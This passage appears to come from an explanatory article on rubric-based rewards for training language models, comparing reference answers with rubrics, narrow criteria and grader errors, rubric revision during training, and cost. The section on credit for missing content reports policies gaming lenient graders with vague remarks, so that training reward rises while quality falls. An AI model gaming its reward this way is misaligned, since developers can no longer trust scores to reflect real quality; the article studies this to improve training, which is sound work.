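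The IFEval result may still reveal a weakness of references. A policy rewarded for resembling stored answers could learn to use their usual format regardless of what the user asks for. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But the score of 10.5 is far below that of the model trained with no guide, which could also mean that something else went wrong in that run.

On HealthBench, the reference answers did best and the question-specific rubrics worst, the reverse of what Gunjal and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Gunjal and colleagues trained on medical questions, while only 14% of the questions in *ARES* were about medicine. Another is that a rubric written from one web document may focus on that document's facts, whereas HealthBench rewards broad and cautious advice. Neither paper tests these explanations, so it's unclear whether rubrics or references work better for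 medical conversations.

### How the reference gets back in

If the model writing the back-pain rubric copies too much from the stored answer, the third criterion might become "recommends ibuprofen". The score of the response that recommends a heat pack would then fall from 0.87 to 0.67, while the other response would keep its score.

Partial credit gives the heat-pack response limited protection because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight samples recommend ibuprofen, one recommends heat, and all eight score the same on the other criteria. The heat-pack sample gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the criterion's weight, the same as if a right-or-wrong grader had rejected only that sample. In most real groups, samples also differ on other criteria, which weakens the effect.

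One of the rubrics Gunjal and colleagues published has this problem. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the patient's base deficit of 40 (a measure of the excess acid) by body weight and by 0.3 to get 780 units, then recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for using that formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 3 for the calculation leading to 780. Doctors also use other formulas, including one based on the patient's bicarbonate level. A response that used one of those and recommended a different but defensible starting dose would lose 13 of the 22 points.

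The instructions told the model writing the rubric that the reference was ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive" and should be used only as guidance. This evidently wasn't enough to prevent the copying. For questions that require a set form of conclusion, the instructions also suggested an essential criterion requiring the words "The final answer is (B)", so a correct response could lose points for its format, as it can with a rule-based checker. Li and colleagues told their rubric writer to describe meaning and not exact wording. That should help with paraphrases, but a criterion can accurately describe a formula's meaning and still exclude every other formula.

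When the reference is short, the model that writes the rubric supplies more of the criteria itself. In another example from Gunjal and colleagues, the whole reference is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one criterion, worth 5 of 24 points, comes from that sentence. The model wrote the rest from the question and its own knowledge, including a criterion that requires discussing a solubility constant normally used for salts.

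The rubric writer therefore has to choose between the reference and its own knowledge, just as a model grader does when the two disagree. A developer could check for narrow criteria by collecting good responses that take different approaches and seeing which criteria they fail, much as Zhang and colleagues used alternative patches to check software tests.

### Credit for something the response doesn't contain

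*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies the opposite failure. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit for asking.

To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required but keep the general remarks. As a control, GPT-5.5 also made a version of each response that kept the required content but not the general remarks. The table shows how often two graders still gave credit.

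| Grader | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Each grader noticed the missing content in less than half of the cases. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left some of that content in, the figures in the middle column are too high, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

This gives a policy an easy way to earn reward. In the back-pain example, "see a doctor if you are worried" might earn the five points for naming warning signs. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either grader, its training reward rose, but the scores that three stronger models gave it fell.

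One proposed remedy is to have the grader score each criterion on whether the response satisfies the requirement, contains the required content, and has evidence to support it, then keep the lowest of the three scores. Qwen3-4B trained with the full method, which also revises the rubric, scored 13.0% for accuracy on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% after ordinary rubric training. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of that gain. Each result comes from one run. Taking the lowest score can also cause more false negatives, because one mistaken low score is enough to deny credit.

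### A better grader can't repair a bad criterion

A grader that credits a response for warning signs it doesn't mention is misapplying a sound criterion, and a more capable grader should make fewer such mistakes. But if the criterion is "recommends ibuprofen", a more capable grader will only be more consistent in rejecting a response that recommends a heat pack instead, so the developer has to change the criterion.

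Vague wording falls between these cases. Fan and Yoon contrast "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". A response that mentions regional differences arguably satisfies the first wording, so if the grader accepts it, it would be unfair to count that as a grader error.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that tried to separate wrongly given credit from wrongly withheld credit. Measured against a panel of leading models, a weak grader wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of cases on medical rubrics and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. As training with the weak medical grader continued, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%.

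A strong grader showed no such rise. But when other models compared responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those models have their own biases, so this doesn't prove that training made the responses worse, but it suggests that the policy met criteria that left out much of what makes a response good.

Missing criteria seem to do less damage than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which scores declined gradually as rubrics became less complete, but fell from 23.4 to 2.9 when the researchers reversed the criteria. Requiring one author's method is a milder fault than reversing a criterion, but it also penalises good responses.

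### Does it help to revise the rubric during training?

A developer can revise a rubric after seeing how the policy responds to it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on writing and role-play, using the same training data, number of samples and grading model for every method. Every five training steps, a language-model agent examined recent responses and their scores, looked for faults in the reward and proposed changes. The training program tried these changes on saved responses and adopted one only if it corrected the fault without spoiling other scores. The agent could change the criteria, how the grader scored them (for example, with a checklist or penalties) and how the scores were combined.

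The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three models that judged the final responses.

| Reward used in training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Revised criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Revised criteria and scoring | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final revised version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

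Revising the criteria alone added only 0.3 points in writing and 1.2 in role-play over the fixed task rubric that the revisions started from. Most of the large gain in role-play required changes to the scoring as well. When the researchers used the final version from the beginning, it did little better than a fixed rubric, so much of the benefit seems to come from revising it as the policy's weaknesses change. Fan and Yoon got a similar result. A model retrained with their final rubric scored 9.0% on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0% when the rubric was revised during training.

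Other gains from revising rubrics are also hard to attribute to better criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.0% when each prompt's rubric stayed fixed. The method also skips updates from groups of responses whose scores barely differ. Without that step, it scored 70.8%.

None of this shows that revision makes a rubric more open to different answers. The agent in *EvoRS* looked for undeserved rewards, overlooked failures and scores that no longer separated good responses from bad ones. Fan and Yoon allow a revision to clarify a criterion but not to change what it requires. Their method could therefore clarify "recommends ibuprofen" but couldn't replace it with "suggests a suitable way to relieve the pain". To correct a narrow criterion, a revision method would have to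 look for good responses that lose points and be free to relax the requirement.

### When is a rubric worth the cost?

Rubrics written by people are expensive. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, experts wrote about 1,100 tasks and more than 19,000 criteria, or roughly 17 per task. Models can write criteria far more cheaply, but the *ARES* collection contains 1.1 million of them, too many to check by hand.

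Grading with rubrics also takes more compute. With 16 samples per question and 7.5 criteria, as in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, judging each criterion separately takes 120 calls to the grader. A two-stage equivalence checker would need at most 16, all to a small model. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate calls because a grader that judges several criteria together may let one affect another. But in *Rubrics as Rewards*, giving each sample a single overall score took only one call per sample and produced better policies, so the extra calls may not be worthwhile in training.

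A cheaper grader can also reduce the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch used two models to grade three AI research systems on 931 criteria. Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the systems in the same order, although the two models disagreed on about one verdict in five. Rubrics seem to help weak graders most. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%.

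A rubric adds little when a question has one short answer. A rubric for the trigonometry problem whose answer is π/4 would need a criterion such as "gives the angle as π/4", and the grader would still have to recognise 45° as equal. Gunjal and colleagues point out that grading against a known answer amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. An equivalence checker does this grading with less computation.

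A rubric is more useful when a good response has to do several things and can do each in different ways, as with medical advice or the fire-safety questions from South Korea. Most of its criteria should describe what the response must achieve. They should require specific figures or methods only where the task leaves no alternative. Many training sets contain both kinds of question, and a developer can grade each differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either alone.
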